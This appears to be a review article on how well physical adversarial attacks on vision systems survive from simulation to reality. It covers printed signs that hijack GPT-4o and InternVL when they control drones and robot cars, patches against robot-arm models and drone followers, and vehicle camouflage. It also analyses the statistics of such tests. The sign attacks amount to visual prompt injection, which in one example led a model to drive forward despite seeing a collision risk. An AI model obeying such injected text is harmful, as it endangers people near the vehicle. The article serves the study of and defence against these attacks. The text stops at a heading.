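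In digital tests on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the headline attack success rates are 72.8% for making a drone choose a crowded roof to land on, 81.8% for changing a driving command and 92.0% for making a drone mistake a civilian car for a police car. The driving figure comes from signs that software pasted into real street photographs, although it is described as a simulation result. The drone images come from the CARLA simulator, but software pasted the signs into those too.

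In the physical test, a small robotic car faced a second one that blocked its path, so the correct command was to stop. The group photographed the scene, searched for the best sign using digital copies, printed it and took new photographs with the robot's camera. They varied the light and the positions of the obstacle and the sign. The table compares these results with the digital ones on images not used in the search. The second victim model is InternVL2.5, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

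| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing, CARLA images | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Police-car search, CARLA images | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving, street photographs | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic car, printed sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, printed sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

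The printed signs raised GPT-4o's error rate by 83 to 88 percentage points, compared with 80 for the digital signs in street photographs. Both tests used the same models, but the robot test used new signs designed for the robot's surroundings and a simplified version of the driving task, so the difference doesn't show that printing strengthened the attack. The researchers report no digital success rate for the signs they printed, so the retained effect can't be calculated from these results.

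They still show that a printed command can work very well, probably because large letters don't depend on fine detail that a printer or camera might lose. Colour also matters. In the drone-landing test, GPT-4o obeyed signs with well-chosen words in 25.5% of cases when the colours were plain, and in 72.8% when the search also chose the colours. No control used a printed sign with neutral words, which would show how often the model errs merely because a sign is there.

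In one example, GPT-4o noted that the car might hit something if it moved forward, but still chose to proceed because the sign suggested this was safe.

### From photographs to a moving car

Burbano and colleagues describe the robot test as closed-loop, but they calculated the success rates from photographs. The number of wrong answers may understate what would happen to a moving car, because a correct "stop" doesn't undo an earlier "proceed". Suppose that the car creeps forward on each "proceed", waits on each "stop" and reaches the obstacle after five forward moves. If each answer were independent and InternVL made errors at the same rates as on the photographs, the car would hit the obstacle within 20 decisions 99.8% of the time with the sign on the obstacle, and 26% of the time without any sign. That difference of 74 percentage points is twice the 37 measured on photographs. Real answers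 to similar images would tend to match, and the view would change as the car approached, so the true figure could be quite different.

The paper reports a success rate for only one closed-loop test, which was simulated. In the drone simulator AirSim, a "Safe to land" sign on a debris-covered roof diverted the drone to that roof in 92% of runs. Without the sign, the drone always chose the clear roof. The group didn't repeat this test with a real drone.

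### Robot arms

The main results in *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which tests attacks on vision-language-action models, have columns headed "simulated" and "physical", both from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The headings refer to the material used to make the patch, which was either simulator recordings or video of real robots, so the columns are not a paired simulation and real-world test.

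The patch covers about 5% of the camera image. The researchers optimised it on OpenVLA and tested it on newer versions that they treated as unknown to the attacker. One of these completed 98.3% of the tasks without a patch, 5.8% with the patch made from simulator recordings and 40.3% with the one made from real video. The drop in success with the real-video patch was 63% of the drop with the simulator patch, but neither test used a real robot, so this figure does not measure how much of the attack's effect remains in reality.

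The physical test covered three tasks, and the arm failed in all three trials with the patch. The researchers call the test qualitative, and so few trials are compatible with a true failure rate below 40%. They do not report how often the arm failed at the same tasks without the patch. Stronger evidence that the pattern's design matters comes from LIBERO, where a patch of random noise lowered OpenVLA's success rate only from 76.5% to 71.7%, while the optimised patches lowered it to below 3%.

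Lu and colleagues suggest that physical attacks are harder because real robots smooth their movements and have mechanical slack that partly absorbs wrong commands. That could well be true, but it can't explain the gap in their results, because both sets of runs used the same simulated arm. Cluttered and blurred training video is a more likely cause. The arm in the real trials also didn't recover in any of the attacked runs.

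Newer studies come closer to a proper comparison. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) tests its attack on a real Aloha robot and defines a "transfer rate", the same idea as the retained effect. The attack lowered success rates by 14% to 19% when one camera saw the adversarial object and by 31% to 40% when three did, so a real arm that blocks a camera's view could weaken the attack. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) reports that adversarial cubes and cylinders designed in simulation also misled a real robot, with a "slight performance degradation" that it attributes to lighting, shadows and print quality.

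*Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026), which studies tampered training simulations instead of camera attacks, placed each real object in preset positions so that errors in locating the object wouldn't count as effects of the attack. *BadWAM* (2026) tested only in simulation because its researchers couldn't predict how badly a real robot might behave under their attack.

### A drone that follows another drone

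In the robot-car and robot-arm tests, the adversarial sign or patch has no controller of its own. In *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023) attacked a palm-sized drone that follows a person. They mounted printed patches on a second drone, which moves in response to the first. The attacked drone uses a small network, PULP-Frontnet, to estimate the person's position from greyscale images, and steers to keep the person in the middle of its view.

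The attack makes the network report a position that the attacker has chosen. For a camera image C, the software adjusts the patch P and its place in the image T to reduce

$$\left\|\bar p - f(\text{place}(C,P,T))\right\|_2,$$

the distance between the chosen position and the network's estimate. During the flight, the attacking drone calculates where it must hover, and which patch it must show, to draw the victim along a planned path.

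The digital tests used patches pasted into recorded images and measured the error in the network's estimate. An earlier paper, *Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues, 2023), included only digital tests and predicted that an attacker could take control of the drone. The digital tests also showed that patches could lose effectiveness for a reason unrelated to printing or light. The drone runs a compressed version of the network that uses less precise numbers, and some patches worked poorly on it. With one optimisation method, patches made for the full network had an average error of 0.192 on the compressed one, four times the 0.048 of patches made for the compressed network.

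The physical tests were three flight experiments with two patches. The researchers measured the victim's average distance from the attacker's planned path, which moved up to half a metre to either side.

| Who was present besides the victim | Average distance from the planned path |
|---|---|
| A person only | 0.57 m |
| The attacking drone only | 0.47 m |
| A person and the attacking drone | 0.34 m |

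The 0.34 metres partly reflects the person's route, so it may not mean that the attack works best when a person is there to compete with it. Hanfeld and colleagues explain that the person distracted the victim drone in the second half of that flight and happened to lead it closer to the planned path. The distance is also a weak measure of control. If the planned path swung from side to side in a sine wave, a drone hovering at its midpoint would average 0.32 metres from the path, less than in any of the three experiments.

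These figures can't give a retained effect, because one test measures errors in single images and the other measures distances in flight. In the flights, the printed patch caused so much drag that the attacking drone couldn't fly fast, a problem no image test could have shown. The researchers blame this problem for the large distances from the path.

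## Which conditions caused the drop?

Viewing angle, distance and lighting are the best-supported explanations for why an attack loses effect in the real world. When researchers changed each of these but kept the same patch, the results changed greatly. Many researchers also blame printing, but the controlled evidence on colour is mixed.

### From the file to the detector

*PhyCamo* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a camouflage study presented at AAAI, divides a physical attack into four steps. The attacker designs the pattern in software, prints it and sticks it on the object, photographs the object, and runs the detector on the photographs. The photography step is worth splitting in two, because light and viewpoint change how the object looks, while the camera changes how that appearance is recorded. An attack can therefore lose its effect in five places: making the pattern, fixing it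 to the object, lighting and viewing it, recording it, and running the model.

The group optimised its own camouflage pattern and reimplementations of six older ones against YOLOv3. It tested the patterns in simulated images and on a 1:64 model Audi less than 10 centimetres long. The table gives the success rates of the group's own pattern and the average change for all seven.

| Detector | Simulated success, own pattern | Model-car success, own pattern | Average change, seven patterns |
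|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (attacked) | 96.7% | 75.2% | −23 points |
| Faster R-CNN | 77.8% | 75.1% | −16 points |
| Mask R-CNN | 69.1% | 80.1% | +2 points |
| YOLOv5 | 77.6% | 68.5% | +5 points |

All of these rates come from the end of the process. Zhang and colleagues give no success rate after printing alone, or for the same print before and after they stuck it on the car, so their results don't show how much each step contributed to the 21.5-point fall on YOLOv3. They could have isolated the printing step by scanning the print and putting the scan back on the simulated car.

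At the last step, average success fell by 23 points on one detector and rose by 5 on another, although all four detectors were tested on the same prints and presumably the same photographs. The same printing, light and camera can therefore appear to ruin an attack or help it, depending on the detector. Part of the difference may come from how often each detector missed a plain model car, which the study doesn't report.

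Zhang and colleagues also plotted attack success against camera distance and height. Their pattern remained more effective than the others as the distance changed, which they attribute to training images that showed the car at more sizes and brightness levels. They concede that their method can't account for how the pattern blurs as the camera moves away.

### Three grades of evidence

The evidence for a cause is controlled if researchers varied only that condition. It is concurrent if the condition and the result changed together, but other things changed too. The evidence is weakest for a proposed cause, which researchers offer as an explanation without testing it.

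Suppose a patch fools a detector in 80% of photographs taken at noon from 5 metres, but in 40% of those taken at dusk from 10 metres. Photographs taken at dusk from 5 metres would show whether distance or light caused the drop. The patch would still fool the detector in 80% of them if distance was the cause, but in only 40% if light was. Taking more photographs under the original two conditions wouldn't separate the two explanations. The evening pictures of the wrapped Peugeot have this weakness, since the camera positions probably changed along with the light.

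Papers most often propose a cause for the drop without confirming it. *TRAP* (2026), which uses patches to mislead robots controlled by vision-language-action models, attributes the weakness of uncorrected patches to printing, the camera and the lighting. Its evidence is a pair of images in which the digital and printed patches visibly differ. Stocco and colleagues also suggest, but do not confirm, that image noise protected their model car.

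Controlled evidence can show that a condition can weaken an attack, but not that it did so in another study. Bright light may wash out a patch, but it can't explain a loss measured in the shade. To explain the gap, the condition also has to differ between the simulated and real-world tests. If both use the same viewing angles, a patch that fails from the side will fail in both, and the angle won't contribute to the gap.

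### One room, changed one condition at a time

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) compared real changes in a room's conditions with their digital equivalents. They arranged a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person in one indoor scene, and printed two kinds of patch on ordinary paper. The global patch, made for YOLOv3, is meant to suppress every detection from anywhere in the scene. The local patch, made for YOLOv5, has to overlap the object it hides. The researchers changed the conditions in the room, then tried to reproduce the results by pasting the global patch into an image of the scene and altering it in software.

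For the global patch, size and angle had similar effects in both settings. A larger patch suppressed more detections. The patch still worked when tilted up to about 40 degrees away from the camera, but lost its effect when rotated more than 20 degrees in the image plane. The digital patch was stronger throughout, even when size and angle matched. Schack and colleagues tested the effect of position mainly in software, where the patch stopped hiding the tennis racket once the two were about 400 pixels apart.

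In the real-world tests, the local patch lost most of its effect when it was tilted or made smaller. YOLOv5's confidence in the tennis racket was 0.92 without a patch and 0.13 with an 11-centimetre patch facing the camera. When the researchers tilted the patch by 30 degrees, the confidence rose to 0.60 in one direction and 0.77 in the other. With a 7-centimetre patch, the confidence was 0.86. In the size tests, the researchers also used a patch of random noise as a control.

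Lighting caused the largest disagreements between the simulated and real-world tests. The researchers fixed the camera's exposure and varied the room's brightness from 4 to 61 lux. Changing the brightness in software hardly affected the global patch, but in the room the patch lost all its effect once the light was strong enough to cause clipping. Clipping happens when bright areas reach the camera's maximum value and lose detail.

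The local patch responded differently, and its response varied by object. As the light rose from 4 to 61 lux, YOLOv5's confidence in the attacked picture of a person fell from 0.63 to 0.01, so the patch worked better. Its confidence in the attacked tennis racket rose from zero at 6 lux to 0.71 at 61 lux. The room, printer, camera and detector were the same, so brighter light doesn't always weaken a patch. Schack and colleagues suspect that the local patch had fewer bright spots and so clipped less, but this doesn't explain why the patch worked less well on the racket in brighter light.

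To test hue, the researchers used a colour-changing bulb. The bulb also changed the scene's brightness, so they trained a small neural network to find the combination of hue, brightness, contrast and saturation changes that best imitated each photograph. In the worst case, YOLOv3's mean average precision was 0.40 in the real scene and 0.14 in its digital imitation, so the patch suppressed far fewer detections in the real scene. The researchers call this a discrepancy of about 64%.

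That figure compares two detection scores, not the share of the attack effect that was lost. If the score without the patch had been 0.80 in both settings, for example, the effect would have fallen from 0.66 to 0.40, a loss of 39%. The imitation was also imperfect, because the network learned from only 23 photographs. The experiment does show that a simple colour adjustment in software is a poor substitute for coloured light. In the room, the global patch failed at hues between 200 and 300 degrees on the colour wheel, whereas the software test showed only slight disturbances, between 150 and 200 degrees.

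Schack and colleagues also ran software tests relevant to the effects of the printer and camera. When they blurred the image heavily, YOLOv3 did equally well with and without the patch, so the patch needs some fine detail to work. Reducing the number of colours made little difference. They also pasted in an imitation of the printed patch, whose colours are duller in photographs, and it worked about as well as the original. Dull colours alone therefore probably don't explain this patch's weaker results in the room.

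These results come from one scene and two detectors released between 2018 and 2020. The study separates conditions that most paired tests change together, though it isn't itself a paired test because its digital patches are pasted.

### One patch in a rebuilt scene

Yuan and Zhang added realistic perspective to a digital test by rendering rebuilt scenes. In each of the seven scenes they also tested physically, they attached a printed patch to an object, such as a stop sign, a laptop or a book. They photographed each scene from about 300 viewpoints, estimated the camera's position for every photograph and rendered the rebuilt scene from the same position. An attack succeeded if the victim model, a vision transformer, gave the label the attacker had chosen.

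The 99.30% agreement reported for this method is a comparison of overall averages. For any group of views, they define it as

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - |\text{rendered success rate} - \text{physical success rate}|.$$

Overestimates and underestimates can therefore cancel out, so the table gives the success rates for separate groups of views.

| Distance | Angle from the front | Printed patch | Patch in rebuilt scene | Pasted patch |
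|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |

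The rebuilt scene was wrong by an average of 6.3 points across the eight groups, and pasting by 19.0. Beyond 3 metres, however, pasting came closer to the physical results. Its estimates there were too pessimistic, while those from the rebuilt scene were too optimistic by 15 to 17 points.

The patch in the rebuilt scene was never printed or photographed, but within 3 metres it did about as well as the printed one. In these scenes, printing, lighting and the camera together must have weakened the attack only slightly at short range, unless errors in the reconstruction offset the loss. The results differ noticeably only at longer range. Yuan and Zhang suspect errors in the reconstruction and the estimated camera positions, which matter more when the object covers fewer pixels. Real blur could have the same effect, but they didn't test for it.

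The physical results alone show how the attack's success varied with distance and angle, but not whether either caused the drop. Between 1 and 3 metres, the printed patch did best at the steepest angles, which is hard to explain if only the angle differs between rows. The mix of the seven objects photographed may also differ from row to row.

Rendering removes this problem because the patch and scene stay the same. In a larger test without physical captures, Yuan and Zhang rebuilt 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes. They varied the camera view along nine dimensions, including distance, height, direction and zoom, and rendered 2,457 views per scene. The attack usually succeeded most often near the view used to make the patch, and less often as the camera moved away. Rolling the camera had less effect because the patch kept its size and shape in the image.

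They also varied how they made the patch. Without expectation over transformation, it worked almost only in its original view. Training with changes of viewpoint and size restored most of its success at different angles, while training only with blur and noise, or only with camera faults, did almost nothing. The penalty for unprintable colours made little difference, but nobody printed these patches, so this test couldn't have shown its benefit.

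### Patches on thousands of real signs

Yuan and Zhang's method lets an evaluator move the camera but not change the lighting, which is fixed when the scene is photographed. For *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) collected 14,651 road signs from real street photographs and wrote software that draws a patch on each one to match that sign's perspective and lighting. The signs cover a wide range of real daylight, distances and street backgrounds, but each appears from only one viewpoint, and the patch is never printed.

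The lighting correction changes every pixel value P of the patch to

$$P' = \alpha P + \beta,$$

where the software takes α (contrast) and β (brightness) from the sign's own pixels. If a sign in shadow has values between about 0.1 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, α is 0.4 and β is 0.1. A white spot on the patch, with a value of 1, then becomes a grey 0.5.

Leaving out the lighting correction raised the attack success rate by 14 percentage points on Faster R-CNN and by 23 on YOLOF, a 2021 detector. Simplifying the perspective correction made less difference. Hingun and colleagues changed only one correction at a time, keeping the other at its normal setting. Their results suggest that many digital tests overstate how well attacks work because they draw the patch with more contrast than the sign around it.

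They also compared their benchmark with a common shortcut, which is to place a drawn sign at random on a background photograph. With a 10-inch square patch, the attack succeeded on 73.1% of drawn signs and 39.2% of real ones for Faster R-CNN, and on 88.6% and 38.9% for YOLOF. The types of sign that were easiest to attack in one test weren't reliably the easiest in the other. These gaps are larger than the effect of the lighting correction, but they can't be attributed to any one change, because the sign, the light, the perspective and the images used to make the patch all changed together.

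To check the drawing method, Hingun and colleagues photographed 44 pairs of real signs with and without a printed patch. The drawn patch differed from the photographed one by about 0.11 on the scale from 0 to 1, or 28 steps out of 255. The drawn patches therefore look roughly right, but the researchers didn't use these pairs to test whether drawn patches fool a detector as often as printed ones.

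### Ink, fit and camera

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) ran the strictest test of colour in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, which studied patches on vehicle roofs seen from a drone. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find out what their printer could reproduce. They then optimised one patch with only those colours and another with an evenly spaced digital palette. They kept all 17 other recorded settings the same and repeated each optimisation three times.

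In simulation, the printable colours made the attack stronger on three of six conventional segmentation models, by 12 percentage points in one case. They made it weaker on two of four detectors and on a segmentation model that takes text prompts. These comparisons use net success rates, which subtract the rate for a control patch of the same size. Tests with eleven more patches showed that neither the number of inks nor the strength of the colours explained the difference. The choice of hues did matter, as palettes that were otherwise alike gave net success rates from 3.5% to 13.6%.

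The experiment covers which colours the attacker may use, but not the effect of printing them inaccurately. Shrestha and colleagues tested printed decals and detected no effect, but the uncertainty in their result allows a success rate of up to 13.3%. The simulated rate was 12.1%, so the result is compatible with no drop from simulation.

There is plenty of evidence that printing introduces errors, but little that these errors weaken attacks. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) photographed patches with a smartphone, a stereo camera and a dashcam, and found that 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital and printed versions. This percentage counts barely visible differences the same as large ones. The study also found differences between consecutive shots of the same scene, but it only inferred that either kind of difference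 reduces attack success.

*Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) directly compares the effect of fit to the surface, using camouflage printed with and without a correction to the map that places the texture on the object. The uncorrected print had distortions that people could hardly see, but it lowered the detector's accuracy less than the corrected one. This makes it more plausible that stretching and cutting the Peugeot's pattern weakened it.

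There is less evidence about cameras. Schack and colleagues repeated their brightness and hue tests with a second webcam to check that the results weren't specific to one device. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites earlier work in which differences between cameras strongly affected how stable an attack was.

The best evidence on backgrounds comes from Huang and colleagues, whose 3D-printed objects fooled one classifier twice as often on one surface as on another. Yuan and Zhang found that patches made for one scene hardly worked in other scenes with the same type of object, but the individual object had changed along with the background.

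The table leaves out the choice of renderer, which can change the simulated result before anyone prints anything.

| Condition | Best evidence | Grade | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and print | Shrestha and colleagues, two sets of colours with otherwise identical settings | Controlled, in simulation only | From 12 points stronger to somewhat weaker with printable colours, depending on the model |
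| Fit to the surface | *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, prints with and without a correction | Controlled, physical | Smaller fall in accuracy without the correction |
| Distance and angle | Angle: Schack and colleagues, tilted patch. Distance: Yuan and Zhang, rebuilt scenes | Angle: controlled, physical. Distance: controlled in renderings, concurrent in photographs | Angle: confidence in the racket up from 0.13 to 0.60 or 0.77 at 30°. Distance: success down from about 61% at 1 to 3 m to 25% beyond 3 m in frontal photographs |
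| Light | Schack and colleagues, brightness of a room; Hingun and colleagues, lighting correction | Controlled, physical and digital | Global patch lost all its effect when the image clipped; 14 to 23 points of success in the digital test |
| Background | Huang and colleagues, the same ten printed objects on different surfaces | Mostly controlled, physical; light and camera path may have differed | 42% against 85% success on one classifier |
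| Camera | Schack and colleagues, blurred images | Controlled, in software only; proposed for real cameras | No effect left under heavy blur |
| Victim model | Zhang and colleagues, seven printed patterns on four detectors | Controlled, physical, but without clean baselines | Average change from simulation to model car between −23 and +5 points |

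## How reliable were the physical tests?

Most physical tests show convincingly that an attack can work on a real object, but few measure precisely how often it works. Researchers typically made one copy of a pattern, took it to a few places and photographed it many times, which yields much less information than the number of photographs suggests. Very large effects are credible despite these weaknesses, but a gap of ten or fifteen percentage points between simulation and reality often isn't.

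### What ten tests consisted of

The table below lists what ten groups made, photographed and compared. The first row describes the original test of the DAS camouflage, in *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (2021). The FCA group later tested the same pattern. The last column gives each study's weakest physical result, as a rough guide to whether the researchers published their failures.

| Study | What they made | Photographs or runs | Controls in the physical half | Victim models | Weakest physical result reported |
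|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* | Toy car with four patterns | 144 per pattern in three surroundings; number of days not stated | Plain car | Four classifiers, four detectors | YOLOv5 still found the car in 92% of photographs |
| Wang and colleagues, FCA | Toy car with four patterns | 144 per pattern in three surroundings; number of days not stated | Plain car | Four detectors | YOLOv5 still found the car in 65% |
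| Suryanto and colleagues, *ACTIVE* | One camouflaged 1:10 car | 240 per car in five places | Plain car | Five detectors | YOLOv7 still found the car in 49% |
| Zhou and colleagues, *RAUCA* | Five camouflaged 1:12 cars | 552 per car, by day, at night and in artificial fog | Plain car | YOLOv3 | Two older patterns did better in fog |
| Zhu and colleagues, infrared stickers | Stickers for two real cars and a model | 3,688 images from 30 videos of the real cars | Plain car and random stickers | Faster R-CNN | 85% of model cars missed, against 91% of real ones |
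| Di and colleagues | One wrapped Peugeot | 394 in total; split between plain and wrapped not stated | Plain car, a week apart | Six detectors | Two detectors missed fewer wrapped cars than plain ones |
| Shen and colleagues | One printed stop-sign attack | 20 drives on one road; number of days not stated | Not stated | Faster R-CNN | Correlation of 0.62 on one drive |
| Athalye and colleagues | Turtle and baseball | 100 per object | Unaltered prints | Inception v3 | Baseball got the chosen label in 59% |
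| Cao and colleagues | Full-size cube and miniature cone | 108 frames of the cube; 20 positions for the cone | Ordinary cube and cone | Apollo's camera and lidar models | Cone missed at 18 of 20 positions |
| Stocco and colleagues | Nothing printed; software altered the camera images | 36 attacked laps on one track | 50 attack-free laps per network | Three steering networks | One network completed every attacked lap |

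Nine of the ten tests include an unaltered object or attack-free runs. Of the six tests on cars, only the one with infrared stickers also included a random pattern. *ALLUDE* uses both ordinary paint and a random-noise texture as standard controls in its simulated tests. A physical test could use the same controls by printing one more pattern.

The studies also rarely give margins of error. The two toy-car studies and Di and colleagues report each physical score as a single percentage, without indicating how much it might change in a repeat test. Shen and colleagues do give the lowest and highest correlations among their drives.

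The number of photographs can be unclear even when a paper states it. Wang and colleagues list eight directions, three distances and three surroundings, which makes 72 combinations, but they report 144 pictures. Their scores are multiples of 1/144, so 144 is probably right. Perhaps they took two pictures of each view or left a condition off the list. If they took two nearly identical pictures of each view, the test had only about 72 distinct photographs.

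The physical tests were small largely because money was limited. Both toy-car papers mention limited funds, and *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* cites budget and time. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* compares individual confidence scores with a threshold, on the grounds that average precision would be unreliable with so few physical images. This comparison supports a weaker claim but suits the evidence better.

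### Two groups, the same two patterns

The toy-car studies are a rare case where one group repeated another's physical test, so we can check whether the result holds up. Both groups printed DAS and the older CAMOU pattern, stuck them on a toy car and ran the same four kinds of detector. The table shows how many percentage points each pattern took off the detection score. It leaves out SSD and Faster R-CNN because the FCA paper may have swapped their physical scores.

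| Pattern | Detector | Original DAS test | FCA group's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | YOLOv5 | 7.6 | 0.0 |
| DAS | Mask R-CNN | 38.9 | 28.5 |
| CAMOU | YOLOv5 | 0.7 | 27.8 |
| CAMOU | Mask R-CNN | 30.6 | 43.1 |

In the original test, DAS lowered the score more than CAMOU on all four detectors, but in the FCA group's test the ranking was reversed on all four.

YOLOv5 missed the CAMOU-covered toy in one of 144 photographs in the first test and in 40 of 144 in the second, a difference that chance can't explain. The groups used different printers and phones, and probably different toys. The DAS group also took pictures from directly above, whereas the FCA group lists no camera heights. The CAMOU pattern itself may have differed between the tests, if each group had to recreate it. More photographs in either test would have narrowed its margin of error but wouldn't have revealed the disagreement.

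The FCA paper also contains a copying error. It lists SSD's simulated score on cars covered in DAS as 68.81, but the original paper, which it cites as the source of its simulated scores, lists 65.81. With the original figure, DAS retained 168% of its simulated effect on SSD in the FCA group's test, rather than the 207% calculated from the FCA paper alone.

### Three trials, five videos, one print

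A success rate from a few trials is compatible with a wide range of true rates. If an attack succeeds in all n trials, the lower end of the usual 95% interval is the rate p at which such a run would happen only 2.5% of the time:

$$p^n = 0.025, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 0.025^{1/n}.$$

Lu and colleagues had only three trials with their robot arm, and all three succeeded. That gives a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 100% for the success rate. Ten successes in ten trials would raise the lower end to 69%, and getting it above 90% would take 36 successes in 36 trials.

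Video seems to solve this problem because it supplies thousands of frames, but neighbouring frames show nearly the same view in the same light. If n frames come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between outcomes within a group, the frames are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. A thousand frames from five videos make groups of 200. With r = 0.3, they count as 1,000/60.7, or about 16. Recording ten times as many frames in the same five videos would raise this only to about 17. Fifty videos of 20 frames each would count as 149, with no increase in the number of frames.

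The value r = 0.3 is an assumption. It would mean that an attack with an average success rate of 50% typically does about 27 points better or worse in any one video. Researchers could calculate r for their own tests from the success rate in each video. At r = 0.3, the 3,688 infrared images would count as about 98 independent images, split among cars with optimised stickers, random stickers and no stickers. That is still more than enough to show an effect as large as the one the stickers had.

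Smaller differences are less reliable. YOLOv5 found the FCA-covered toy in 65% of 144 photographs, with a margin of error of about 8 points if the photographs are independent. But they were taken in only three surroundings. If results from the same surroundings had a correlation of even 0.1, the 144 photographs would be equivalent to about 25 independent ones, and the margin would grow to about 19 points.

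Neither calculation accounts for variation between prints. If a group makes only one copy of a pattern, that copy's colour errors and creases affect every photograph, and taking more photographs won't show whether another copy would do better. Suppose three copies of a patch succeed in 50%, 60% and 70% of photographs. The average is 60%, but with only three copies, the 95% confidence interval for the average over all possible copies runs from about 35% to 85%. A group that had made only the third copy would have reported 70%, perhaps with a margin of error of 2 points.

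Real prints do vary in colour, as Athalye and colleagues found, but how much this changes success rates is unknown for most attacks.

### Which patterns get printed and published

Some papers report choosing which designs to test physically. Sitawarin and colleagues printed road signs that had already done well in software, and Suryanto and colleagues printed the version of *ACTIVE* that worked best against YOLOv3. This is sensible for showing that an attack is possible, but it distorts comparisons with simulation. If ten designs each have a true success rate of 50% and are each tested on 100 independent simulated images, the luckiest will score about 58%. If researchers print that one and it succeeds in 50% of photographs, its success rate will seem to have dropped 8 points in the real world, even though the true rate is unchanged.

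Choosing among physical results has the opposite effect. Suppose ten groups photograph attacks that again have a true success rate of 50%, and each group takes 20 independent pictures. If only the three groups with the best results publish, the published average will be about 62%, and readers will conclude that attacks survive printing better than they do.

Nobody has documented how often tests of physical attacks are reported selectively. We can only infer that it happens, because a paper that proposes a new attack is easier to publish if the attack works. The example pictures in such papers may be selected too. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues' 2026 patch study shows only successes, so readers can't tell how many other pictures the researchers took.

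Some weak or negative results do get published. Shen and colleagues recount that a 2017 paper at a workshop for negative results argued that there was no need to worry about adversarial examples in object detection for autonomous vehicles. Two papers with successful physical demonstrations followed in 2018. Di and colleagues made a weak result the main finding of their paper. A lack of physical tests also doesn't imply that they failed, since *Dynamic Deception* openly skipped them for reasons of cost and safety.

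### A thousand photographs by twenty people

Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *APRICOT*, took a very different approach from the studies in the table. They optimised 60 patches, each meant to make a detector report an everyday object that isn't there, such as an apple or a suitcase. There was one square and one round patch for each combination of ten objects and three detectors. They printed the patches on matte card and gave three to each of 20 volunteers, who photographed them in at least five public places, choosing the distance, angle and lighting themselves. This produced 1,011 photographs, between 10 and 42 of each patch.

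At r = 0.3, the photographs would be equivalent to about 176 independent photographs if grouped by patch, or about 64 if grouped by photographer. Both are far more than the 16 from five long videos with about the same total number of images.

For comparison, Braunegg and colleagues pasted each patch into 15 existing photographs. The table shows how often the patches fooled the detector they were made for into reporting either the chosen object or any object at all.

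| Detector | Chosen object, pasted | Chosen object, printed | Any object, pasted | Any object, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

The printed patches did much worse than the pasted ones, and worse than most of the printed objects in the other studies, partly because they took up less of the picture. The pasted patches filled 5% to 25% of it, but the volunteers stood further away, so their printed patches typically filled about 2%, which is smaller than any size used in the optimisation. Among patches that filled less than 10% of the picture, the printed ones made Faster R-CNN report the chosen object in 15% of cases and the pasted ones in 7%. The overall drop from 50% to 17% for that detector and goal may therefore have little to do with printing. Reports of any object still fell from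 80% to 41% among the small patches, so size explains less of that drop.

APRICOT also has weaknesses. Each patch seems to have been printed only once, so a bad print would be mistaken for a bad pattern. About a quarter of the photographs show a patch on bent card. The researchers printed no random patches as a control. The detectors often reported square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts, so an ordinary colourful disc might have fooled them too. The detectors all date from 2017 or earlier, so the rates are of historical interest.

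But the photographs are public, so others can check and extend the work. *Segment and Complete* (2021) traced the exact outline of every patch and used the photographs to test a defence against other researchers' attacks.

### Code and common standards

Published code makes a physical test easier to repeat. In a 2022 review of driving-security papers, Shen and colleagues found code for 7 of the 34 papers from security conferences. For attacks that interfere directly with a sensor, such as firing a laser at a lidar, they found it for one in 12. Code was available for more than half of the papers from computer-vision and machine-learning conferences. They suspect that fewer security papers have public code because many of the attacks need special hardware, which is harder to share than software.

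They could reproduce ShapeShifter from its published code, but the SIB attack had no public code, and they couldn't match its reported effectiveness. Instead, they simulated SIB's effect by making the detector fail at the rates reported in the original SIB paper, which assumes those rates are accurate.

Some newer projects, including *ALLUDE* in 2026, have released code, but these few examples don't show whether the share of projects that do so has risen. To establish what happened in a physical test, other researchers need the photographs and the printed file as well as the code.

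*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) covered 69 papers and listed shared benchmark datasets and a uniform criterion for physical tests among the problems still to solve. Shen and colleagues were more concerned about papers that never test the whole vehicle. Only 7.4% of the work on camera-based object detection included such a test, whereas two similar reviews found whole-system tests for all the drone attacks and 94% of the speech-recognition attacks.

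### A better paired test

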